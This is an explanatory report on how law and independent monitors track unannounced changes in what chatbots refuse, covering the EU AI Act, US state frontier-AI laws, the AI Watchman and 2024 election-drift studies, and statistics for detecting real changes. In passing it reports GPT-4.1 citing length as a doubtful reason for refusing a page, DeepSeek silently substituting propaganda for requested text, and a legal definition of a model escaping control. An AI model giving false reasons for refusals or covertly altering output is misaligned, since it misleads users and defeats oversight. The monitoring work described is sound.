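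A system is high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. The European Commission gives three examples: a system that targets political ads, a chatbot that a campaign builds to win support for a candidate, and a tool that recommends parties to voters. A chatbot that gives neutral information on behalf of election authorities is not high-risk.

It is less clear whether general chatbots such as ChatGPT count as high-risk. *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, quotes an exemption for general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, such as a chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice. The organization thinks a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as high-risk, but finds the draft unclear on how far this goes. The Commission plans to adopt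 the final version by the end of 2026.

If that reading is right, a silent update could change a chatbot's legal category. For example, if a developer loosened a filter and the chatbot started recommending parties to voters, the developer could have to meet the high-risk requirements and monitor its own compliance from December 2027. Article 72 still wouldn't require the developer to tell voters about the update. The election category doesn't cover answers about abortion or suicide.

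Other parts of the act apply to general-purpose models whatever people use them for. *Article 53*, also in the European Commission's text, requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. They must give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, and provide separate information to companies that build products on the model. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content, which wouldn't reveal a change in the model's answers. Even the confidential documentation might not mention a change to the filter, because the duty concerns the model and the filter is usually a separate program.

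The most demanding rules apply to models with *systemic risk*. The European Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses this risk. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by RGPD, requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page includes foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale.

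An update that led a popular chatbot to encourage suicidal users could well meet that definition. This is probably the act's strongest basis for dealing with an unannounced change on a sensitive topic. But the developer is the first to judge the risk, and it reports incidents to the authorities, not the public. A moderate rise in refusals about abortion would be much harder to bring under these rules.

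Developers can use the EU's *code of practice* for general-purpose models to show that they comply. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all of them, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the code covers documentation, monitoring and reporting updates, but it has the same problem with undefined terms like "material". The Commission's numerical guide to when a modification is substantial is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training. Editing a filter or system prompt requires almost no computing power, however much it changes the answers. The code would therefore require action on the abortion change only if the developer decided that the change was material.

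The public could learn about a change if the authorities investigated. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to demand information from companies under its supervision and to inspect them, and it must publish its decisions on violations. A published decision could explain a change months later, once somebody else had noticed it.

### American law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, comes closest to requiring repeated tests of what a system does. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The law doesn't cover what chatbots tell the public, including about abortion. Even in hiring, the audit is due yearly, whether or not the tool has changed. If an unannounced update made a tool more biased a month after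 its audit, the employer could rely on the old result for another eleven months. Three of the four models in Facchini's 2025 audit disappeared in less time.

Three state laws cover the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting among the features the California and New York laws share. The Illinois law closely follows their definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its wording is a good guide to all three.

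The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is about catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

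Developers must report *critical safety incidents* within 72 hours, but the definition is similarly narrow. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers about suicide could contribute to many deaths over a year without causing such an incident. A separate California law on companion chatbots deals with suicide, but the three frontier laws were not written for such harms. A change in answers about abortion or an election would clearly not require a report.

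A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, so each can largely set its own threshold. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Even if retraining changed all of a model's answers about abortion, the report could comply with the law without mentioning abortion.

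Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The developer must give the auditor access to the relevant unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The law does not require the auditor to question the model and compare its answers with the previous year's.

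The audit could still matter if a developer made a more specific promise, such as committing in its safety framework to publish a report whenever its model's refusal rate on certain questions changed by five percentage points. The auditor could check whether the developer had published those reports, and the state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the law only requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risks, so a developer has little reason to include questions about abortion or elections. Cities in Illinois can't require developers to include them either, because the act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

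## How is a monitor of sensitive topics built, and what has it caught?

Developers rarely have to announce that a model now treats a subject differently, so outsiders have to infer such changes from the model's answers. Two academic teams have done this for sensitive topics and published their methods. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that counts how often models refuse. During the 2024 US election campaign, Cen and colleagues measured how far each day's answers differed from a model's average answer. Both systems detected changes that no company had announced, as well as some apparent changes that the monitor itself probably caused.

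### AI Watchman's question panel

The panel starts from subjects that the Pew Research Center studies, such as abortion, gun policy and religion. Dai and colleagues kept 401 of these topics and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They used Wikipedia's own search to collect about ten pages for each topic. Some topic names were poor search terms ("Non-U.S. Governments" returned pages about the US government), so they used GPT-4o to suggest other phrases for those topics and picked the pages by hand. After removing irrelevant pages and duplicates, they had 3,121 pages on 421 topics, sorted into 52 categories.

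They froze every page as it was in June 2025. If the monitor had fetched the current page each time, a Wikipedia editor could have triggered a refusal by adding a graphic passage, and the refusal would have looked like a change in the model.

The team chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone. Its articles contain little swearing or propaganda, so a refusal is more likely to be a response to the subject than to the style. The team used Microsoft's translation service to translate all the pages into Chinese, which let them test the same text in both languages.

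The prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the text of the page. This suits a monitor because there is only one correct response, so a program can check it without judging its quality. But people rarely ask chatbots to repeat encyclopedia pages, and a model that won't repeat the page "Medical abortion" might still explain the procedure to someone who asks about it. A 20 percent refusal rate on abortion pages therefore doesn't mean that one in five people who ask about abortion get no answer.

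Counting refusals also doesn't measure accuracy, so AI Watchman would count a confident but wrong answer as cooperative. Danaé Metaxa, one of AI Watchman's creators, later tested chatbots on the abortion laws of all 50 US states. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) reports that the answers were about 78 percent accurate on average, ranging from 99 percent for Vermont to 44 percent for North Dakota. Accuracy was much lower in states with more restrictions.

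The system sent the pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's API every two weeks, because one round took about ten days. It also sent them every week to OpenAI's *moderation endpoint*, a separate program that labels text in categories such as violent, sexual or hateful and can serve as a filter. A public website showed the results, with a graph for each service and a table of individual responses.

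### Recognizing a refusal

Some refusals are error codes, such as the message "Content Exists Risk" that DeepSeek's API returns instead of an answer. To find refusals written as ordinary sentences, the team examined all the responses in each model's first round and listed the phrases that marked a refusal, such as "I can't repeat" and "beyond my current scope". After that, a program flagged any response that contained one of these phrases.

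The lists caught every refusal in the first round, but their phrases came from that same round. If a developer changes how its model words a refusal, the program will miss the new wording and record a fall in refusals. Dai and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-5 came out and they needed an almost entirely new list.

The program also doesn't count it as a refusal when a model responds but replaces what the user asked for with something else. In February 2025, before the regular rounds began, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in English. In April it responded, but replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's rules count only the first response as a refusal, so the monitor would have recorded an improvement.

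This affects one of the main results, that GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of pages while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less, and Dai and colleagues see the drop as confirmation. But they also found that GPT-5 often offers a summary or a version with passages removed, so some of the drop may come from such responses replacing open refusals. The team developed separate programs to detect these responses but left the programs out of the regular monitor, because finding the patterns meant reading hundreds of responses by hand.

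In its first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. From August 15, 2025, the monitor responded to such a refusal by cutting the page to its first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and asking again. It counted the page as refused only if the second attempt also failed. Even so, GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.

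GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that it was too long, but Dai and colleagues doubt that this was the real reason. Although the page is longer than about 97 percent of the others, the model had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. There was therefore no fixed limit, though a long page could still be more likely to fail than a short one. Wikipedia's articles on presidents and wars tend to be long, and GPT-4.1's most refused category was US political figures, led by Joe Biden, so the ranking of topics may partly reflect article length. Comparing each sensitive page with an uncontroversial page of the same length would help to settle this.

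Refusal rates from before and after the retry rule, such as those for July and September, also aren't directly comparable. The rule can only remove refusals, so GPT-4.1's rate should have fallen in mid-August even if the model stayed the same.

### DeepSeek on topics sensitive in China

The largest difference that AI Watchman found was between companies. The table gives average refusal rates for the summer of 2025.

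| Service | All pages | Topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of the pages on topics sensitive in China, averaged over the two languages. None of the weaknesses above could produce a gap this large. DeepSeek was also very consistent, with only seven pages in English and three in Chinese that it refused in some rounds and repeated in others, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. However, a one-off audit would have found this result without a monitor.

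The moderation endpoint gave nearly the same result in every complete round from June to September, flagging 89 or 90 of the panel's 3,774 entries. (There are more entries than pages, probably because a page that belongs to several topics counts once for each.) The endpoint labelled about four fifths of the flagged content as violent, including a passage on the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Stable results like these are useful to a monitor because they suggest that the team's own software wasn't creating changes.

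Some rounds were incomplete, which can make a model appear to change when it hasn't. DeepSeek's measured refusal rate in English rose from 2.5 percent on August 14 to 4.7 percent on August 29, but the second round covered only 1,480 of the 3,774 entries, and the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. The completed part probably contained a larger share of the Chinese topics. A journalist who saw only the percentages could have reported that DeepSeek's censorship had nearly doubled in two weeks.

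### The Israel and abortion spikes

AI Watchman's two best-known findings are sudden rises in refusals by OpenAI's models. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent between August 18 and September 1, 2025. Israel and Hamas were negotiating over a ceasefire in Gaza at the time, and Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure.

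Each topic has about ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four more pages. The new retry rule was in force on both dates, so it can't explain the rise. But the August 18 round covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries, so the starting figure of 20 percent may be based on fewer than ten pages. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, and some of these may have too. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no increase, so if OpenAI changed a policy, it did so for only one model. A year later, Metaxa and Engler wrote only that the rate "may have substantially increased", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

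The abortion finding is stronger because the team checked it. In the round dated September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from zero to 20 percent, its highest in any category up to then. The refusals were on two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the model's stated reasons included "potentially dangerous procedural details". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion pages reached 30 percent, or three pages.

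Models vary from one run to the next, so the team sent four of the pages another 100 times each, apparently to GPT-4.1:

- "History of abortion" drew a refusal all 100 times.
- "Abortion", one of the newly refused pages, drew an open refusal 88 times and a disguised one the other 12 times.
- "Anti-abortion movements", which the monitor had never recorded as refused, drew a refusal 75 times.
- "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included as a control, never drew one.

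The reruns show that GPT-4.1's refusal of the "Abortion" page was not a fluke. They don't directly show that its refusals had increased, because nobody had run the page 100 times in August. But the monitor had recorded no refusal in two consecutive earlier rounds, and the chance of that would be about 1.4 percent if the model had openly refused the page 88 percent of the time all along. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably rose, and for GPT-4.1 that seems right.

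AI Watchman listed the page "Anti-abortion movements" as one that the model would repeat, but the model refused it three times out of four. The monitor asked about each page once per round, so many of its other entries could be wrong in the same way. Metaxa and Engler now advise repeating each prompt fifteen to twenty-five times.

The cause is much less certain. OpenAI announced no change. Texas legislators were debating a bill that would let private citizens sue people who distribute abortion pills, and they passed it on September 3. The timing fits a reaction to the bill, but it equally fits a routine safety update that made the models more careful with drug dosages, which is closer to the reasons in GPT-5's responses. The monitor dates each response by when the whole batch finished, so the GPT-5 refusals came before the vote, possibly by several days. If OpenAI was reacting to the bill,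 it must have done so while legislators were still debating it.

Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its baseline a week later. A monitor that ran strictly every two weeks could easily have missed the whole episode. AI Watchman now runs weekly, but in August 2026 Metaxa and Engler still gave the Israel and abortion cases as their examples of its findings, and they described the results as preliminary.

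### Separating a changed model from a changed world

Frozen Wikipedia pages keep the news out of the test. That doesn't work for an election, because people ask about the news. If a chatbot's answer about Kamala Harris changed in August 2024, the developer might have changed the model, or the answer might reflect the news that Harris had become the Democratic nominee.

Cen and colleagues dealt with this by using different types of question. *Endogenous* questions have answers that the campaign shouldn't affect, such as the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024. *Exogenous* questions have answers that could change with events, such as which candidate voters trust more on the economy. *Baseline* questions are unrelated to the election and come from standard tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and medicine.

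If all three kinds of answer shift on the same day, the developer has probably changed the whole model. If the answers about the election shift but the answers about mathematics and medicine don't, the developer has more likely added an election safeguard. If only the exogenous answers shift, and the model can search the web, the simplest explanation is that something happened in the campaign.

The team added a second control by testing models with and without web search. Eight of the twelve models were offline, so a debate or a scandal couldn't affect their answers unless the developer retrained them or changed the system around them. Of the four models with search, Perplexity's had its own. The team built the other three by connecting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google Search, so it could compare each with its offline version.

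Gemini answered differently with and without search when asked which candidate voters trusted most on the economy. The version with search named Harris and Donald Trump and cited recent polls, and in mid-September its answers began to switch between a Harris lead and an even split. The offline version kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate". On August 14 it cited a "recent poll" with exact percentages, even though it could not look one up.

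The team asked each of 573 questions, 158 endogenous and 415 exogenous, in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Republican" or "Explain your reasoning". With 32 baseline questions, this came to 12,638 prompts. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, the team sent most of the prompts daily and sent the baseline questions and a few others weekly.

A fixed panel of questions can't adjust to events. Joe Biden left the race on July 21, two days before the regular rounds began. The researchers added questions about Harris but kept the ones about Biden, because dropping them would have broken the series. No question named the vice-presidential candidates.

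### Turning answers into a curve

Nobody can read millions of answers, so the team used a program to convert each one into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. You can think of each list as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

To compare two arrows **u** and **v**, the team calculated the *cosine distance*:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

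The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the distance is 1.

For each model and question, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all answers from the campaign and measured how far each day's answer was from that average. They averaged these distances over a group of questions and plotted the result by date. A lasting change appears on the plot as a step amid the jitter from random variation.

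The method can miss a change in a model's answers. If a model gave one stock answer until the middle of the campaign and a different one afterwards, the average would lie halfway between the two. The distance from that average would then be the same before and after the change, and the curve would show no step. Comparing each day with the first week would avoid this. The distance also can't show what changed, since a reworded apology may move the curve as much as a wrong date, so the team had to go back and read examples.

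### What changed during the 2024 campaign

Cen and colleagues found gradual drift, day-to-day jitter and three clear steps, on September 3, September 24 and October 2.

The October step happened because the team was using the alias gpt-4o, which OpenAI pointed to a newer snapshot between October 2 and 3. The step appears only in GPT-4o's curves. This is good evidence that the method works, because it detected a change that the team could confirm independently.

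The September 3 step is harder to explain. It appears in several GPT and Claude models but not in Gemini, and it is large for predictions and exit polls but not for facts about the election process. The change in wording was small. Before September 3, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually began by explaining that such a prediction wasn't possible. Afterward, it typically began with an apology and called any breakdown by gender speculative.

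It would be odd for OpenAI and Anthropic to change several models on the same day, especially since the team was requesting a fixed snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. A change in the team's own software would be a simpler explanation. According to a footnote in the paper, the study switched versions of Perplexity's model that same day, September 3. If someone updated the code for the switch, the update could also have altered how the questions reached the other models. The paper doesn't confirm this, and a code update wouldn't explain why Gemini stayed the same. Still, the step is only weak evidence that either company changed its models.

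Another unexplained shift came on September 24, when offline Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to exogenous questions changed but its endogenous answers did not. Before that date, the model said in one answer that Harris's predicted ratings were still unfavourable overall. Afterwards it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". In another answer, it had declined to say how people with different incomes would vote, and the next day it added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. In a model with search, this pattern would suggest that campaign news had affected the answers. The offline model had no obvious way to receive news, so the cause was probably a change in the service or in the team's software.

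The jitter was also a surprise, because the team had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. At that setting, the offline models should have given nearly the same answer every day. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers still varied a lot, while Claude 3 Haiku's varied very little, so a change that would stand out in Haiku's answers could go unnoticed in Gemini's.

To save on fees, the team cut off every answer after 128 *tokens*, the word fragments in which models process text, and this distorted some of the results. Models with search often used all 128 tokens restating the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search looked unusually stable, partly because many of its answers were cut off before any substantive content. GPT-4o with search changed abruptly in mid-October, which may have come from a rise in the number of unfinished answers.

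Many models declined to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred predictions from the models' answers about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of Trump voters, 20 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of all voters will call crime important. Those numbers are consistent only if the two groups are the same size, so the model has implicitly predicted a tie. The team did this calculation for many questions. GPT-4o's answers implied more Trump voters when the question was about how well the government was working, and more Harris voters when it was about education or climate change. Sometimes no mix of voters could produce its numbers. The method can therefore get around some refusals, but it doesn't reveal a single implicit forecast that a monitor could track through a campaign.

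### What the two systems cost

Cen and colleagues published their bills, which few research teams do.

| Service | Paid | Credits from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $13,779 | none |
| OpenAI | $7,222 | $10,000 |
| Perplexity | $4,635 | none |
| Serper (search for the three added-on models) | $4,125 | none |
| Google | $2,222 | $1,300 |
| ValueSerp (Google results for comparison) | $1,499 | none |
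| Total | $33,482 | $11,300 |

The real price of the computing was therefore $44,782 for less than four months, not counting anyone's time. The team asked Anthropic and Perplexity for credits but didn't receive any. The companies that gave credits had no say in the research.

Most of the bill comes from asking each question in 22 ways. The variations were meant to show how models respond to different users, such as Democrats and Republicans. A monitor built only to detect change could use just the plain versions, and the money saved could pay for repeating them.

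AI Watchman is much cheaper per round. In 2025, one round cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. These prices cover one attempt at each page. Repeating every page 100 times, as the team did for the abortion pages, would raise the cost of a full round to more than $20,000.

### The gap between the API and the chatbot

Neither team tested the chatbots that most people use. Cen and colleagues wanted to, but chatbot sites limited how many questions an account could ask, and it was hard to stop earlier chats from influencing later answers. They would have needed new accounts every day. AI Watchman imitates ChatGPT by treating a page as blocked if either the GPT model refuses it or the moderation endpoint flags it. This method relies on earlier research into how ChatGPT seems to filter text and leaves out the system prompt and the routing between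 models.

A model's API and its chatbot can handle sensitive topics very differently. Google restricted what the Gemini chatbot could say about the election, but Cen and colleagues got answers about the candidates from Gemini 1.0 Pro through the API. Someone who read only their data could wrongly conclude that the chatbot discussed the election freely.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the gap more generally. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the APIs and the websites, within seconds of each other. They used fresh chats, turned off memory, and blocked web search or told the model not to use it. The prompts came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher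 for accuracy through the APIs and gave more consistent results. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

They also tried to make the APIs behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the randomness and reasoning settings. This sometimes shifted the results but didn't reliably close the gap. Part of the gap could come from the websites running different model snapshots. None of the nine tests measured refusals on political topics, where filters could matter much more.

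On health questions, answers from the API and ChatGPT differed more in form than in content. In *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), researchers sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API and through ChatGPT, three times each. The answers mentioned much the same diagnoses, tests and referrals either way. But with GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer (377 words on average, against 268) and nearly always invited the user to continue the conversation, while the API's answers did so 71 percent of the time. With GPT-5.4 this reversed, and the API's answers nearly always included the invitation.

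That reversal means a monitor can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later result. The gap also affects phrase lists like AI Watchman's. Pu and colleagues counted answers in which the model used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. GPT-5.4 did this in 42 percent of its API answers and 25 percent of its ChatGPT answers. Most were caveats in health advice rather than refusals, but they show how differently the same model can word its limits in the API and in ChatGPT.

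Some features have no API equivalent, such as ChatGPT's health mode, which can draw on a user's medical records. When Pu and colleagues selected this mode for all 50 questions, it activated for 42, but not for the eight about somebody else's health. An API test wouldn't reveal that a parent asking about a child may get a different service from an adult asking about themselves.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot websites, argues that API measurements can't provide the necessary insight into how chatbots behave with people. That claim is too sweeping for a result like DeepSeek's refusals on Chinese topics, which would hold even if API and website results differed by several points, but it is a fair objection to a result that depends on two abortion pages.

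Testing chatbot websites has become more practical since 2024. Wang and colleagues released a free tool that types prompts into the sites automatically, and they limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, AI Watchman's 3,121 pages would take about two and a half days. The election study's full panel would take more than ten days, too long for a daily monitor, but its 573 plain questions would take about 12 hours. A monitor could run its full panel through the API and put a smaller set of the same questions to the website on the same day, repeating the comparison whenever the developer releases a new model.

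## When is a measured change real?

In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a spike in refusals on abortion. It began when GPT-5 refused two of ten pages, each tested once, after refusing none in earlier rounds. Chance, a fault in the monitor or a change in the service could each cause such a rise, and a monitor has to account for chance and its own faults before it can report a change in the service.

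### Two pages out of ten

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small sets of answers. Two rounds of ten pages give 20 answers, and two of these were refusals, both in the second round. If nothing had changed, the two refusals could have landed anywhere among the 20. Of the 190 possible pairs of places, 45 put both refusals in the second round, a chance of 24 percent. A two-sided test also counts an equally large fall, with both refusals in the first round, which brings the chance to 47 percent. This is the *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. Researchers usually want it below 5 percent. With ten pages, GPT-5 would have had to refuse five that it answered in the first round to meet that threshold.

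Fisher's test treats the pages as interchangeable, but a model refuses some pages every time, most pages never, and a few pages now and then, so it helps to know how often a verdict flips when nothing has changed. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts flipped when the same prompts went to the same models again, even with random word choice turned off. Servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. This can change one word of an answer, which can change the rest. At those rates, a category of ten pages would have two or more flips in 0.4 to 7 percent of rounds. If GPT-5 is as steady as those models, its spike is more surprising than Fisher's test indicates.

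Some services are less consistent than others from round to round. Over the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues recorded 62 pages that GPT-5 refused to repeat in some rounds but repeated in others. For DeepSeek in English, they recorded only seven. Two new refusals would therefore be stronger evidence of a change in DeepSeek than in GPT-5.

### Fifty-two categories at once

With a 5 percent threshold, up to one test in twenty raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. AI Watchman has 52 categories, so testing all of them would produce about 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a round, or 68 a year with a round every two weeks. If the categories vary independently, 93 percent of rounds would contain at least one false alarm. Small categories would produce fewer, because only a large change in a category of ten pages would reach the threshold. But these figures are for one service, and AI Watchman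 follows several.

This affects the abortion finding because nobody had singled out abortion in advance. The topic drew attention because it had the highest refusal rate of any GPT-5 category that week, and in most weeks some category will stand out by chance.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used it when testing services with three sets of prompts, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.01/3. For 52 categories, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. To meet that threshold, GPT-5 would have had to go from refusing none of the ten abortion pages to refusing eight, so a monitor that asks once per page would miss nearly every change.

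The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The monitor ranks its 52 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/52, the next with 0.05 × 2/52, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then flags that category and every category ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flagged changes should be false. A monitor can also name a few categories in advance, such as abortion and elections, test those at a moderate threshold, and treat an unexpected change in any other category as a reason to collect more data.

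### What the reruns add

Dai and colleagues reran four pages 100 times each, apparently on GPT-4.1. The model openly refused "Abortion" 88 times, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 93 percent for the true refusal rate, so it was clearly refusing this page most of the time. The control page had no refusals, which puts its true refusal rate below about 4 percent.

In the reruns, GPT-4.1 refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" 75 percent of the time. If it had refused at that rate all along, the chance of three answers in a row would be 0.25³, or 1.6 percent, so luck is unlikely to explain why it never refused the page in the regular rounds.

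Even so, reruns made after an alarm are weaker evidence than repeats made in every round, because they measure the model only after the apparent change. If a model answered a page both times it was tried, its refusal rate for that page could still be as high as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Twenty tries without a refusal would have lowered that limit to 14 percent.

The alarm also affects which pages get rerun. This coincidence has a 1.6 percent chance of happening on any one page, but if all 173 of GPT-4.1's inconsistent pages behaved like this one, two or three would show it. Someone who reruns those pages will find high refusal rates and may mistake them for a rise.

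Reruns must also follow the same procedure as the regular rounds. Without AI Watchman's retry rule, they would record more refusals of long pages. They must also be prompt, because a late rerun could have missed the week-long GPT-5 spike that Metaxa and Engler describe. If all the reruns went to GPT-4.1, the only evidence for the GPT-5 spike is still two single answers.

Asking about each of the ten pages 20 times in every round would have avoided most of these problems. If GPT-5 had gone from never refusing two pages to always refusing them, the count would have risen from zero to 40 refusals in 200 answers, and the monitor would already have had August's figures for comparison.

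### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers needed depends mainly on the size of the change a monitor wants to catch. If the refusal rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number needed in each round is roughly

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real change. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the formula gives 432 answers per round, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent takes about 140 answers per round, while detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300. A Bonferroni correction for 52 categories raises the 435 to about 950 answers per category.

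Repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler advise, would give 150 to 250 answers for a ten-page category. That is enough to detect a rise from 5 percent to somewhere between 12 and 15 percent, but not a rise to 10 percent. Adding repeats would make the estimate more precise only for the ten chosen pages, so a monitor needs more pages to learn about abortion as a subject.

Researchers have not agreed on how many times to repeat each prompt. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, found no guidance in the literature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests drew different verdicts on different tries. For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority verdict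 of all 20 for 92.5 percent of requests. This rose to 95.1 percent with three answers and 97.8 percent with ten. Larsen recommends at least three tries, and ten or more before a decision about deployment. But *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared the emotions that models and people express, needed 190 repeats per prompt before two batches of answers from the same model looked alike. A refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome, so its rate stabilizes with far fewer repeats than a distribution of emotions does.

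Repeating a request is most useful when it is near the line between answering and refusing. In Larsen's test of one model, 89 percent of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Making every request 20 times would raise that to $224,000 to $286,000. A monitor with less money could ask about most pages once and repeat only a fixed group of borderline pages, as long as it chooses that group before any alarm.

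### Keeping a running total

Comparing each round only with the one before can miss a slow rise. *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, adds up small deviations until the total is convincing evidence of a change.

Suppose a monitor collects 200 answers about abortion every week and normally finds 10 refusals. It wants to catch a rise to 16.

1. Take the midpoint between the normal count and the count worth catching, which is 13.
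2. After each round, subtract 13 from the number of refusals and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that quiet months can't hide a later rise.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, here 8.

| Round | Refusals | Refusals minus 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | +3 | 5 |
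| 5 | 16 | +3 | 8 (alarm) |

None of these rounds would have raised an alarm alone, since an ordinary test at the 5 percent threshold requires 17 refusals. The table also suggests that the rise began in round 3, when the total last rose above zero.

With these settings, a false alarm should occur about once in 280 rounds, or roughly every five years. Across 52 such categories, that is about ten false alarms a year, compared with about 135 from separate weekly tests at the 5 percent threshold. The method depends on a good estimate of the normal count. If the true average were 12 refusals instead of 10, false alarms would be much more common, which is another reason to collect a repeated baseline first.

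### When the monitor changes

Many monitors use a second AI model, a *grader*, to decide whether an answer is a refusal. Larsen had two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. Llama labelled 87 percent of the answers as refusals and Claude 80 percent, mainly because Claude put more of them in a middle category for partial help. A monitor that switched from Llama to Claude between rounds would have reported a fall of almost seven points in the refusal rate, even if every answer had stayed the same. An update to a grader used through an API could have a similar effect, and the people running the monitor might not know about it.

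Graders can also be inconsistent. For 154 requests, one of Larsen's models gave exactly the same answer five times, but Claude, the grader, didn't give all five copies the same label in nine of those cases. Larsen had left Claude's randomness at its default setting, which probably contributed.

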